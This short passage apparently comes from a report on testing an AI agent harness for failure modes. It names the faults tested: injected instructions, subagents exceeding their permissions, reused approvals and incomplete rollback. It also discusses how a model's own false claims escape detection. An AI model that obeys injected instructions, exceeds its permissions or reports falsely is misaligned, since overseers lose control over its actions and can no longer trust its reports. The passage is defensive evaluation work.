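The test covered only one of the problems in this section, incomplete rollback. The other faults it tested were injected instructions, lost constraints, memories with too much authority, reused approvals and subagents that exceeded their permissions. No run involved a model's own false claim, a file edited after it was read, or a reversed memory. The hashes and revocation marks in the records should help with outdated files and memories. A model's own mistake is harder to catch because it has no separate record until the harness copies it into a summary, a note or another agent's task, or the model acts on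 it.
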